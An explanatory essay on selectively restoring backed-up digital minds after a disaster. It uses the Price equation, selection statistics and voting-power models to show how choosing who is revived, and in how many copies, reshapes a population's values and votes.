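# Selective restoration of backed-up minds and the values of a digital population

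## Backed-up minds and the choices restoration involves

Selective restoration means reviving some of the minds in a backup and leaving the rest in storage after a disaster destroys the running population. The minds are digital, meaning they run as software, whether they were copied from human brains or built as AI systems. Such a mind can survive the loss of its machine if a copy is saved elsewhere. After the disaster, whoever controls the remaining computers has to decide whom to restore. If the stored minds disagree about how to live together, that choice also determines which opinions will be common in the new society, even if no one changes their mind.

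Hardly anyone has written about this directly, though the small literature on digital minds touches on it. Carl Shulman has discussed groups of copies that keep returning to a saved state, and Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ* on Cold Takes mentions stable communities that use "digital resets" to prevent certain changes. A more recent memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, covers the period in which advanced AI arrives, setting aside what emulated people might do in the longer run.

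Anyone studying this question therefore has to draw on work from other fields. Population genetics has exact results on what happens to a trait when only some individuals leave descendants. Political economists have studied rulers who reshape their own electorates, and historians have documented demographic engineering, in which a state or other power deliberately changes the size, make-up or location of a population for political ends. Other researchers have examined value lock-in, in which particular values remain dominant in a society for a very long time, and philosophers have long argued about which people ought to exist. Most of this work is not about restored software, so each inference from its cases to this one could be wrong.

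### One person, three files

For human minds, the relevant technology is whole brain emulation, software that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match the original's outputs, while an emulation has to match them by running the same internal causal process, so that it does what the original would do for the same reasons. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and stated views, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make up an answer. A true emulation would find the memory or report that it has none.

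That difference is important for an archive because a restored society will face questions nobody had asked before the disaster, and a diary model cannot reliably answer them as its author would have.

In Karnofsky's sketch of how emulated people might come to exist, tens of thousands of people have their brains scanned. Each digital person at first thinks just like the person who was scanned, but the two diverge as their experiences differ. The digital people have legal rights, take jobs, marry and may copy themselves if they can guarantee the copy a reasonably long life. They need long prepaid contracts because they continue to exist only while the server's owner runs them.

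Suppose one of these people, a schoolteacher called Ruth, uses a backup service. In year 1 the digital Ruth starts running and the service backs her up. In year 5 she copies herself, and one Ruth keeps teaching while the other goes into politics. The service backs up both in year 10. In year 12 a fire destroys the data centre, and Ruth exists only as three files stored on another continent.

The archive is the collection of saved minds that survives the catastrophe. It consists of snapshots, each the complete saved state of one mind at one date. Restoration means running an archived mind again from a snapshot, and what comes back depends on which snapshot is used. The year-1 Ruth has never stood for office, while the year-10 politician has lost only her last two years. A copy is any running mind that started from another mind's saved or current state. A lineage is all the running copies descended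 from the same original mind, so the teacher and the politician belonged to one lineage even though they might have voted against each other.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or a second instance of the original. The answer matters very much for whether two copies restored from the same file should each have a vote, but it hardly matters at first for counting opinions, because the copies start out agreeing about everything.

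### What exists in 2025 and 2026

Nobody can back up or restore a human mind. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The closest attempts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of a roundworm's nervous system. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for the roundworm and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses (the junctions between neurons) is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem.

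A human brain emulation is "likely a few decades away", according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging the 70 million neurons of one mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, and having people check the tracing would cost a further $7–21 billion. AI tools have since cut the cost of checking, but a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Even a human emulation might not be enough for a restoration, which needs to keep the person's values intact. Zanichelli and colleagues place a complete personality profile at the far end of one of their scales, but they don't cover the preservation of personality.

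In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly walking, feeding and grooming beside an animation of its brain. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced "We've uploaded a fruit fly", a claim that *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* quotes and disputes. Eon's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the work more modestly as "still very much a work-in-progress". Carboncopies, an organisation concerned with brain emulation, replied in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* by calling for careful definitions and agreed tests of success. Without such tests, nobody could certify that a restored mind was the one that had been backed up.

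Preserving a dead brain, in the hope that someone will later be able to scan it, is further along. *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, by Aurelia Song, a founder of the company Nectome, describes her method, which fixes the tissue with chemicals, then slowly adds an antifreeze and cools the brain to a glassy state. It won the foundation's prizes for a rabbit and a pig, after two neuroscientists had followed individual neurons through three-dimensional images of the samples. The prize-winning version has to begin before death. Song found that for use after a legal assisted death, the procedure must start within about twelve minutes, and a pig brain she preserved within that time gave results that "appear traceable". The best human brain she has preserved so far, begun about 90 minutes after death, does not pass, because the neuroscientist who reviewed it thought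 its connections could not be traced.

Song sells the service, which is a reason for caution, but she also reports her failures. An independent case report, *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying*, describes a brain that pathologists removed some 20 hours after death. Synapses were still visible, but the surrounding tissue was full of cavities. In *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026) published a protocol for storing chemically fixed whole brains below freezing. A stored brain is at best the raw material for a snapshot, because it would still have to be imaged, and Song judges that imaging a whole brain is well beyond present capabilities.

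For AI systems, the mechanics of archiving and restoration already exist. Developers store a trained model as a file of numbers, called its weights. They copy the file, run many instances from it at the same time, and bring back an older version by loading an older file. A complete snapshot of a running instance would also have to include its working memory, such as the conversation so far, because instances of one model differ only in that. People dispute whether these systems are minds. Shulman and Bostrom allowed in 2020 that digital minds might already exist "to a very limited extent". Karnofsky argues that a detailed enough copy of a human would be conscious, because one could replace a brain's neurons one at a time with digital equivalents without the person ever behaving differently or noticing a change. That argument starts from a human brain, so it does not extend to systems with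 a different design.

Whether digital people are conscious matters less here than one might expect. Karnofsky points out that digital people who felt nothing would still be productive and numerous enough to determine how the future went. A system with stable dispositions and a vote can change the result of an election whether or not it has experiences.

### Why a disaster forces a choice

Storing a mind takes far less hardware than running it. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025, web edition) estimates that a human-scale emulation needs roughly 10 exaflops (ten billion billion operations a second) and 1 to 3 petabytes of working memory. The leading chip considered in the report holds 288 gigabytes, so memory alone would take about 3,500 to 10,400 chips for one person, or 35 to 104 million for ten thousand people. Any world with a million digital minds would have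 much better hardware, but the imbalance would remain, because a running mind constantly occupies processors and fast memory while an archived one occupies only storage. A society that takes backups seriously will therefore tend to have far more minds on file than it could run after losing most of its computers.

Taking turns could ease the shortage. With 10,000 places and a million claimants, each mind could run one day in a hundred. Somebody would still have to set the schedule, though, and a society whose members are awake three or four days a year would struggle to rebuild anything. The shortage may also be temporary. Shulman and Bostrom note that people can build hardware quickly as long as its output pays for it, and seven doublings would turn 10,000 places into 1.28 million. But the new places would not necessarily go to archived minds, because the minds already running could fill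 them with copies of themselves.

So someone has to make four choices, and in Ruth's case they look like this:

1. Who returns. Ruth gets a place or stays in storage.
2. How many copies. One Ruth, or fifty, because a recovering society is short of teachers.
3. Which snapshot. The newcomer of year 1, or one of the two women of year 10.
4. In what order. Ruth wakes in the first week, or after others have written the constitution.

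Whoever controls the surviving machines makes the choices about restoration by default. In Karnofsky's hopeful scenario, regulators have anticipated the problem, and digital people have rights and contracts. In his example of how it goes wrong, the rules let whoever owns a server run whatever they like on it.

### A million minds and one contested question

Here, a population's values are its value distribution, the share of members who hold each value or position. This distribution can change when members join or leave, even if no individual changes.

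In an illustration with invented numbers, an archive holds one million minds, each from a different original person and each starting with a single snapshot. They disagree about one question, how much of the society's computing power should be common property. Each mind's position is a number, and the positions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two-thirds of the minds fall between −1 and 1. Minds that score above 0.25 favour policy B, the more communal option, and the rest oppose it. On this curve 40.13% of minds score above 0.25, so about 401,300 support B and 598,700 oppose it. At first there is room for 10,000 running minds, or 1% of the archive.

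Voting is the simplest way to turn these shares into an outcome. A revived group that mirrored the archive exactly would contain 10,000 × 0.4013 = 4,013 supporters of B. A majority needs 5,001, so B would lose. Replacing 988 opponents with supporters, fewer than one place in ten, would give B a majority. The archive has enough candidates for this, with forty times as many supporters as there are places and sixty times as many opponents.

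The effect is stronger when a few office-holders have the power to decide. If a board of nine chooses who is restored next, five minds can decide for everyone still in storage, and those five may resemble neither the 10,000 nor the million. Policies also need people to carry them out, so B could win the vote and still fail if nearly all the engineers who allocate computing time oppose it and delay the work. Social norms depend on how often people meet others who agree with them. If 40% of people support a position, about two in five of the people a supporter meets will agree with her, but if 4% do, only one in twenty-five will. Some supporters may then keep their views to themselves, and the position will look rarer than it is.

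Real disagreements are more complicated than this example. People hold views on many questions at once, those views come in clusters, and a few people care far more than the rest. The example also assumes that nobody's position changes after revival and that each running mind has one vote and runs at one standard speed. Minds could run at different speeds, though. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that doubling a mind's speed takes close to twice the hardware, up to well beyond human speed. The hardware for 10,000 ordinary minds could therefore run 5,000 minds that think twice as fast, which would do the same amount of work per hour but have half the votes.

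## Choosing which minds to revive

With a million minds in the archive and room to run only 10,000, whoever controls the machines has to choose which to revive. An equation biologists use to describe natural selection gives the exact effect of that choice on the average opinion. In the simplest case, each chosen mind gets one running copy, but the equation also covers unequal numbers of copies.

### The Price equation

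The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, describes how the average of some characteristic differs between two groups, which need not be biological (Gardner 2020, *Price's equation made clear*). Here one group is the archive, the other is the population running after the restoration, and the characteristic is a mind's position on common computing power.

The equation uses four quantities:

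- *z* is an archived mind's position.
- *w* is the number of running copies of that mind.
- *w̄* is the average of *w* over the whole archive, including all the zeros.
- Δ*z* is the average position of a mind's running copies minus the position of the stored original.

Put together, they give

change in average position = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*) / *w̄*

Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of copies and positions, which is the average of *w* × *z* minus the product of the averages of *w* and *z*. It is positive if minds with high positions tend to get more copies and negative if they tend to get fewer. E means the average over the archive. Gardner calls the covariance part selection and the remainder transmission. Selection changes the average because some minds get more copies than others, and transmission changes it because copies differ from their originals.

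If restoration is exact, Δ*z* is zero for every mind and only selection is left. That case is easy to derive. An archive of *N* minds produces *N* × *w̄* running copies, and their positions add up to *N* × E(*wz*). The average position of the running population is therefore E(*wz*) / *w̄*. Subtracting the archive's own average, *z̄*, leaves

E(*wz*) / *w̄* − *z̄* = [E(*wz*) − *w̄* × *z̄*] / *w̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

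For example, an archive might hold four minds with positions (*z*) of −1, 0, 1 and 2, which average 0.5. If the restorer revives one copy each of the last two, the average number of copies (*w*) is 2/4 = 0.5 and the average of *w* × *z* is (1 + 2)/4 = 0.75. The covariance of *w* and *z* is therefore 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Dividing this by the average number of copies gives a shift of 1 in the average position. This matches the direct calculation, since the revived pair average 1.5, which is 1 more than the archive's average.

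Price also showed that the covariance equals the variance of *z* multiplied by the slope of the line that best predicts *w* from *z*. So if all the minds in an archive agree, no list can shift the average. If they disagree, the average shifts only to the extent that a mind's position predicts whether it gets a place.

Some mathematicians think the Price equation is empty, and Nowak and Highfield call it the mathematical equivalent of a tautology. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, agrees that it is a tautology but argues that it is still useful for separating selection from everything else. Gardner likewise says that it defines the parts of a change and does not predict one. That limitation matters less for a restoration than for biology. A biologist has to wait to see how many offspring an animal has, but a restorer decides how many copies of each mind to run.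 A restorer who also knows the minds' positions can calculate the shift at the moment of revival.

### Reviving by opinion

Suppose the restorers want a society that shares its computing power, so they rank the million minds by position and revive the top 10,000. On a bell curve, the top 1% begins 2.33 standard deviations above the average. The average position rises from 0 in the full set to 2.67 among the revived minds, which is the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by the fraction of minds beyond it (0.02665 / 0.01). Everyone revived scores above 0.25, the threshold for supporting policy B, so support for B rises from 40% to 100%.

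Breeders call this gap between the chosen and the whole group they came from the selection differential, *S*. If a farmer bred only from the top 1% of a herd, the calves would show only part of this gap. The breeder's equation, which Frank derives as a special case of Price's equation, gives the response in the next generation as *R* = *S* × *h*². The heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents can pass on.

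Researchers have estimated that share for political attitudes, mostly by comparing identical with non-identical twins. In *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025) review earlier estimates for two attitudes. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for security and established conventions over social change, and genetic differences account for 30% to 50% of its variation. Social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups, including one's own, ranking above others, and genetic differences account for about 30% of its variation. If parents came only from the top 1% on authoritarianism, their children would on average be about 0.3 × 2.67 = 0.80 to 0.5 × 2.67 = 1.33 standard deviations above the old mean. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* lists older, higher estimates for conservatism, including 0.45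 for women and 0.65 for men in a large Virginia study and 0.56 in a Minnesota study of twins who grew up apart. With those figures, the children would average 1.2 to 1.7 standard deviations above the old mean.

These numbers are rough, because twin estimates can include genetic effects that parents do not pass on intact, and because parents also teach. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* compared 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. For most of the seven attitudes studied, parents had influenced their children both genetically and in other ways. Upbringing mattered most for political orientation and egalitarianism, while genes mattered most for religiousness and social liberalism. However, agreement within families is weak evidence of how much parents transmit. Pete Hatemi of Penn State University warns in PsyPost's *Most parents do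 not successfully transmit their political values to their children* that researchers have often treated the correlation between parents' and children's views as proof of transmission.

Even a genetic clone would be a poor substitute for a snapshot. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* reports that identical twins in the Australian Twin Registry correlated at 0.60 (men) and 0.64 (women) on conservatism. If clones resembled their originals as closely as these twins resembled each other, clones of the top 1% would average 1.6 to 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. Part of the difference between twins is measurement error. An earlier German study cited by Kandler and colleagues corrected for this error and found that identical twins correlated at 0.88 on authoritarianism but only 0.66 on social dominance. The rest comes from experiences the twins did not share, and a snapshot would preserve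 the effects of those experiences.

Frank gives a form of the equation that covers every degree of inheritance from a child to an exact copy. He multiplies the covariance by the slope that relates descendants' traits to their ancestors' traits, which here would measure how faithfully restoration preserves positions. Exact restoration has a slope of 1 and keeps the full 2.67. An emulation method that reproduced people's opinions slightly imperfectly, with a slope of 0.9, would keep 0.9 × 2.67 = 2.40. That is still much more than the parents in these studies could achieve, and it would take one restart instead of a generation.

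### Reviving by skill

Restorers who wanted to be fair might ignore politics and choose minds only for their ability to rebuild the data centres. Suppose they rank the archive by engineering skill and revive the top 1%. Suppose also that skill follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.2 with support for B. This correlation is low. Differences in skill account for only 4% (0.2²) of the variation in opinion, and many excellent engineers oppose B.

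The engineers average 2.67 on skill and 0.2 × 2.67 = 0.53 on position. Their positions vary nearly as much as the archive's did, with a standard deviation of 0.98. The threshold for supporting B, 0.25, is now (0.53 − 0.25) / 0.98 = 0.29 standard deviations below their average. About 61% of a bell curve lies above that point, so B wins the vote with the support of roughly 6,100 of the 10,000, even though nobody asked about it.

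Frank's version for two traits makes the mechanism explicit. With *y* for skill,

*w̄* × change in *z* = β*wz* × Var(*z*) + β*wy* × Cov(*y*, *z*)

Here β*wz* is the effect of a mind's position on its number of copies with skill held constant, and β*wy* is the effect of skill with position held constant. Restorers who ignore positions make β*wz* zero, but they don't change Cov(*y*, *z*), the association between skill and position already in the archive. In this example, that association produces the whole shift.

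The effect grows as places become scarcer. These are the results for the same correlation of 0.2 at different levels of scarcity (invented numbers again):

| Share of the archive revived | Average skill of those revived | Average position | Support for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.80 | 0.16 | 46% |
| One in ten | 1.75 | 0.35 | 54% |
| One in a hundred | 2.67 | 0.53 | 61% |
| One in a thousand | 3.37 | 0.67 | 67% |

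If a society had lost only half its capacity and revived its better engineers, B could still lose. After a worse disaster, B would win comfortably under the same policy. If there is only one place for every hundred minds, a correlation of about 0.25 / 2.67 = 0.09 between engineering skill and support for B is enough for a majority. A correlation that small accounts for less than 1% of the variation in opinion, and few people would notice it among their colleagues.

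Selecting teachers might instead correlate negatively with support for B, and a correlation of −0.2 would cut that support to about 21%. Two equally well-meant lists, one made to rebuild the hardware and one to rebuild the schools, could therefore produce societies whose support for B differs by 40 percentage points, even though neither list was drawn up with B in mind.

The figure of 0.2 is a guess, and the real one would vary with the skill, the question and the kind of people who bought backups. There is some reason to expect that it would not be zero. *Great minds think different* summarises an account by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in which personality traits lead children down different paths, and those paths make some ideologies fit better than others. If so, people's work and politics partly come from the same traits. But even the sign of a correlation can be hard to guess. Kandler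 and colleagues cite research in which authoritarianism and social dominance both tended to rise with age, yet in their own sample the adolescents scored higher than the older siblings. A restorer who revived the young because they had more years ahead of them could not be sure whether this would raise or lower those traits in the new society.

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy run by brain emulations, which he calls ems. He told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that most ems would be copies of the few hundred humans who were most productive in that world, and that they would keep mostly the same range of desires as humans, even desires that no longer served a purpose. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, Hanson thinks up to a thousand people, most of them chosen for productivity, would supply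 all the variation in values that the em economy needs.

Bryan Caplan, another economist, objected on Econlib (2016) that a tiny hand-picked sample would mostly consist of "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who were content to serve their employers. In a later Econlib post (2016), he added that humans would at first control both which brains to copy and the circumstances in which the copies woke up. Caplan expects employers to select for obedience deliberately, but the same result could come about unintentionally if the traits that make people productive also make them less likely to complain.

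Hanson and Caplan could both be partly right. The ems might have every kind of human desire and still hold an average position far from humanity's. If the founders were the 1,000 most productive of eight billion people, their average productivity would be about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean. If productivity had a correlation of 0.2 with position, their average position would differ from everyone else's by about 1.1 standard deviations, and about 80% of them would support B on the running example's question. Only the rough size of these figures is meaningful, because a bell curve is a poor guide to the top one in eight million. Hanson's claim is also about what an economy needs, which is a separate matter from what its members would vote for.

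### A lottery and the views it misses

If the restorers draw 10,000 names at random, every mind has a one in a hundred chance of being restored. Gardner shows that, averaged over all possible outcomes, selection depends only on each individual's expected number of copies. In a lottery that number is 0.01 for everyone, so the expected covariance between being restored and any trait is zero. This holds even for traits nobody has thought of measuring, which is the main advantage of a lottery over a carefully balanced list.

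A single draw will still differ slightly from the archive. The share supporting B has a standard deviation of √(0.4013 × 0.5987 / 10,000), or about 0.49 percentage points, so in about 19 draws out of 20 it will be within one point of the archive's 40%. B will not win a majority by luck, because that would take a draw some twenty standard deviations above the expected value.

A lottery for 10,000 places is almost perfectly representative, but luck matters much more when the group is small. If only nine minds could run at first and a lottery picked them, supporters of B would be a majority about 27% of the time.

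Uncommon views can disappear even when as many as 10,000 minds are drawn at random from a million. Suppose 100 of the million hold a minority view, such as that nobody should ever run two copies of the same person. Each has a 99% chance of staying in storage, so the probability that none of them is revived is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. There is also about a 37% chance that exactly one is revived, and that person would have to argue for the view alone in a society of 10,000. The chance that two or more are revived is only about 26%.

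An archive holds many small minorities. If it had 50 minority views, each with its own 100 holders, about 18 of the views would on average be missing from the first 10,000 minds revived. When each mind has a 1% chance of being revived, a view needs about 300 holders in the archive to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. Losing these views would barely change the average position on the main question.

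Choosing by skill can make a minority view much less likely to survive. Suppose the 100 people who hold it are, on average, half a standard deviation less skilled at engineering than everyone else. Each then has about a 0.24% chance of reaching the top 1%, and the probability that none does rises to about 79%. If they were better engineers than average, choosing by skill would make the view more likely to survive.

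Hanson's world would start with even fewer people. If 300 founders were drawn at random, a view held by one person in a thousand would be absent with probability 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. With 1,000 founders, the probability would be about 37%. The missing minds could still be restored from storage, whereas a species that loses a gene has to wait for a mutation to bring it back. But everyone who holds the missing view would be in storage, so none of them could ask to be revived on the grounds that their view is neglected.

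### Where the simple model fails

The average position in a society can stay the same while the society changes a great deal. Suppose the restorers revive the 5,000 strongest supporters of common computing and its 5,000 strongest opponents, perhaps so that both sides have capable advocates. The average position remains 0, but support for B rises from 40% to 50%, and the new society has no moderates, because everyone in it is at least 2.58 standard deviations from the centre.

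A milder version of this may already happen in human populations because some people have more children than others. In *Political Attitude and Fertility*, a worldwide survey of 152,380 people, Fieder and Huber (2018) found that people at both political extremes had more children than those in the middle, more so on the right than on the left. The pattern was inconsistent when they analysed countries separately. Frank points out that *z* can be any measurement. If *z* is the squared distance from the average, Price's equation tracks the variance, or how spread out opinions are. In the example of the two extremes, the variance rises from 1 to about 8.4. If *z* is 1 for supporters and 0 for opponents, the equation instead tracks the share of supporters. A restorer who wants to know how a list will change the population's opinions should run the calculation in all these forms.

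People's views on different questions are also correlated. In the German sample, authoritarianism and social dominance correlated at 0.42. If that held throughout an archive, reviving the top 1% on authoritarianism would also raise social dominance by about 0.42 × 2.67 = 1.12 standard deviations. Separate calculations for each question would reveal that increase, but they can miss a change in how the answers combine. For example, two unrelated yes-or-no questions might each divide the archive in half, so that a quarter of the minds hold each possible pair of answers. If the restorers revive only minds that answer yes to both or no to both, in equal numbers, each question still splits the population in half. But nobody is left who agrees with one camp on the first question and the other camp on the second, so nobody is well placed to broker a deal between them.

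The calculations so far assume that restorers know what people think, but questionnaires are imprecise even when everyone answers honestly. The German study measured authoritarianism with four questions, which had a combined reliability of about 0.59, meaning that roughly 59% of the variation in scores reflected real differences. The correlation between scores and true positions is the square root of that, about 0.77. Restorers who picked the top 1% of scores would therefore shift the true average by about 0.77 × 2.67 = 2.05 standard deviations, which is less than the 2.67 they would get with perfect measurement but still a very large change.

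Dishonest answers are harder to correct for. If people know before the disaster that supporters of B will come back first, opponents have a good reason to claim to support it. If one opponent in ten does so, the archive will contain 401,300 real supporters and 59,870 false ones, and a lottery among everyone claiming support would revive about 1,300 opponents among its 10,000 minds. Interviewing a mind before giving it a permanent place wouldn't necessarily help, since it would have the same reason to lie. Because skills are harder to fake than opinions, selecting for a skill may shift values more reliably than selecting for the values directly.

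Price's original equation also assumes that every member of the new population descends from someone in the old one. A recovering society might fill some of its places with AI systems trained after the disaster, which have no archived original. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith extended the equation to allow for such newcomers, and Frank presents a simplified form that weights the two groups by their sizes. If new systems with an average position of 1 took 2,000 of the 10,000 places, the overall average would be about 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, even if a fair lottery among the archived minds, whose average is 0, filled the rest.

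Values respond to circumstances and company, so Δ*z* will not stay at zero for long after revival. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, suggests that emulated people might come to care more about animals than humans do, because they would have no reason to eat them or test drugs on them. It also warns that such arguments should shift probabilities by a few percentage points at most. Price's equation includes such changes in its transmission part but doesn't predict them. Frank also notes that the equation cannot follow a population through repeated rounds of selection without further assumptions.

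A simple model shows how much conformity could matter. Suppose that after revival everyone moves halfway towards the average position of the people around them. The average stays the same, because movements up and down cancel out, but the spread halves. Support for B falls from 40% to 31% in the population revived by lottery, whose average is 0, and rises from 61% to 72% among the engineers, whose average is 0.53. The two societies began 21 points apart because of a weak correlation between people's positions and engineering skill, and conformity widens the gap to 41 points.

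## Choosing how many copies of each mind to run

In most of the examples so far, each chosen mind was restored once. Restorers could also run many copies of the same mind, which no human population policy has been able to do. A government can pay people to have children or bring in settlers who share its opinions, but each child or settler is a separate person who may disagree with the others. Three hundred copies of one person start out with the same opinions, and they are adults who can work and vote as soon as they wake.

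Restorers would have a practical reason to run many copies of one mind. Suppose they need 300 engineers from the earlier archive of one million. The 300 best would average about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean in ability. The single best would be expected to score about 4.9, and so would every copy of her.

Copying the best engineer would also mean that either all 300 engineers support B, the policy of sharing more computing power, or none does. With the earlier correlation of 0.2 between skill and support for B, the chance that all of them support it is about 77%. If the restorers ran 300 separate engineers instead, about 69% of them, or roughly 207 people, would support B.

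### The effective number of lineages

The number of lineages says little about how varied a population is, because one lineage may have thousands of members and the rest one each. A better measure is the effective number of lineages:

effective number = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …)

Each *p* is one lineage's share of the running population. The sum of the squares is the probability that two random draws from the population come from the same lineage. If *k* lineages are all the same size, the sum is *k* × (1/*k*)² = 1/*k*, so the effective number is *k*. If their sizes are unequal, the effective number is smaller. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how much a few firms dominate a market.

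Suppose one mind fills 5,001 of the 10,000 places and 4,999 other minds fill one each. The large lineage's share is 0.5001, and the square of that is 0.2501. The squared shares of the others add 4,999 × 0.0001² = 0.00005. The effective number of lineages is therefore 1 / 0.25015, or about 4, although the population contains 5,000.

This number also determines how much luck can shift a society's average opinion. Suppose a lottery picks the minds and decides which of them get extra copies. The running population's average position is the sum of each lineage's share times its position. Positions in the archive have a variance of 1, and the lottery makes the lineages' positions practically independent, so the variance of the average is the sum of the squared shares. The new society's average typically differs from the archive's by the square root of that, or 1 / √(effective number).

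| How the restorers fill 10,000 places (invented examples) | Lineages | Effective number | Typical shift in average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 minds once each | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| One mind 200 times, 9,800 minds once | 9,801 | 2,008 | 0.02 |
| 50 minds 100 times each, 5,000 minds once | 5,050 | 198 | 0.07 |
| Four minds 2,500 times each | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| One mind 5,001 times, 4,999 minds once | 5,000 | 4 | 0.50 |

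The effective number doesn't measure voting power. The bottom two populations have the same effective number, but one lineage has a majority in the last, while in the other at least three of the four lineages have to agree to form a majority. The population with 200 copies has an effective number of 2,008, which suggests it is very diverse, yet those copies could decide most of its close votes.

### How a small bloc wins votes

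In *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting* (1946), the British geneticist Lionel Penrose asked how much power a small bloc of resolute voters has when everyone else is indifferent and votes at random.

Suppose *n* people each vote by tossing a coin. On average *n*/2 of them vote yes, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. If *b* copies of one mind also vote, all of them yes, then yes wins as long as the number of coin-tossers voting yes is less than *b*/2 below average. That margin is (*b*/2) / (√*n*/2) = *b*/√*n* standard deviations. A bloc of √*n* copies therefore wins about 84% of the time, and a bloc of 2√*n* wins about 98% of the time.

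If 200 copies vote as a bloc and the other 9,800 voters each toss a coin, the bloc needs 4,801 of the others to vote its way. It can expect 4,900, with a standard deviation of 49.5 (half of √9,800). It has about two standard deviations to spare, so it wins about 98% of the time with 2% of the electorate. The necessary share shrinks as the electorate grows. Among a million coin-tossers, about 2,000 copies, or 0.2%, would win as often.

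Of course, people don't vote by tossing coins on questions they care about. The bloc's chances fall quickly if the others lean even slightly against it:

| Share of the other 9,800 who favour the bloc's side | Chance that the bloc's side wins |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 49.5% | 85% |
| 49% | 51% |
| 48% | 3% |
| 40% | practically zero |

Policy B has the support of 40% of the archive, and 200 copies of a supporter would not be enough for it to win. If a lottery filled the remaining places, B would need about 1,650 copies for an even chance of winning and about 1,800 for a 98% chance. This is more than the 988 replacements in the earlier example because the restorers there replaced only opponents, while here the copies also take places from other supporters.

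Voters also influence one another and react to the same news, so their choices aren't independent. Suppose that support among the 9,800 averages 50% over many questions but varies by about five percentage points from one question to the next. The expected vote is still 4,900, but the actual vote now varies by about 490 instead of 49.5, so with a cushion of 100 votes the bloc wins only about 58% of the time. Penrose's calculation is therefore most useful for obscure decisions on which few people hold a view, such as how to allocate storage. Those decisions can matter a lot in a rebuilt society.

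The copies may not stay united either. If each of the 200 votes for the original's position 80% of the time and against it otherwise, and everyone else votes by coin toss, that position's chance of winning falls from 98% to about 88%.

Carl Shulman argues that emulations could form "superorganisms" whose members would sacrifice themselves for common aims. In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson questions whether shared values lead to joint action. He points out that species and human organisations share values much less on large scales than on small ones. Copies that take different jobs also adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learn. He says that even minds with identical values can coordinate poorly. This is a good reason to doubt that a lineage could run a war or a company as one body. The argument is weaker for elections, because people who already agree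 can vote the same way without any planning.

Whether copies agree also depends on what they want. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) write in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that copying an AI with "non-indexical goals" produces a population of identically motivated agents. A non-indexical goal, such as keeping the archive safe, doesn't refer to whoever holds it, so two copies with that goal want the same thing. But if someone wants to be president, their copies are rivals, although they may still agree about how the society should share its computing power.

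### Hanson's clans

Hanson expects a few lineages to dominate even without a disaster. Age of Em's *Introduction* calls all the copies of one original human a clan. The population would number many billions, perhaps trillions, and competition would make most of them copies of the thousand or so founders described earlier. According to *Reason*, each clan could have billions or even trillions of members.

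If everyone came from 1,000 clans, the effective number of lineages could not exceed 1,000 however large the population grew, and unequal clans would lower it further. Suppose the second-largest clan is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third of its size, and so on down to the thousandth. The largest clan then has about 13% of the population, and the effective number is about 34. If a lottery had picked the thousand founders from the example archive, B would get a majority about one time in eight, because its founders would sometimes happen to have the largest clans. If the lottery instead picked 10,000 minds and one copy of each was run, B would almost never get a majority.

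In a passage that Econlib quotes, Hanson suggests that larger clans may tend to supply mass labour markets while smaller ones serve niches. Restorers would also face pressure to match the number of copies to the demand for each kind of work. If a society needs 500 nurses and one archivist, they might run one good nurse 500 times, and her views would count 500 times as much as the archivist's for reasons unrelated to either woman's politics.

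In Age of Em, clans are also legally liable for what their members do, regulate members' behaviour to protect the clan's reputation, and may coach members using the experience of millions of similar copies. Members trust their clan more than other groups. A lineage organised like this would be much more likely to vote as a bloc than 200 people who merely started from the same file.

Bryan Caplan doubts that clans would form. He argues on Econlib that if ems are robot-like, they will belong to their human owners' teams rather than their own. In a restoration, the size of a lineage would then reflect its owner's power. Hanson, who calls his own conclusions "educated and often weak guesses", is predicting what competition would do over time, whereas restorers who wanted a society of a few large clans could create it on the first day.

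### One person, one vote

Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that "reliably support any cause", a democracy must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They present this, like everything else in the paper, as tentative.

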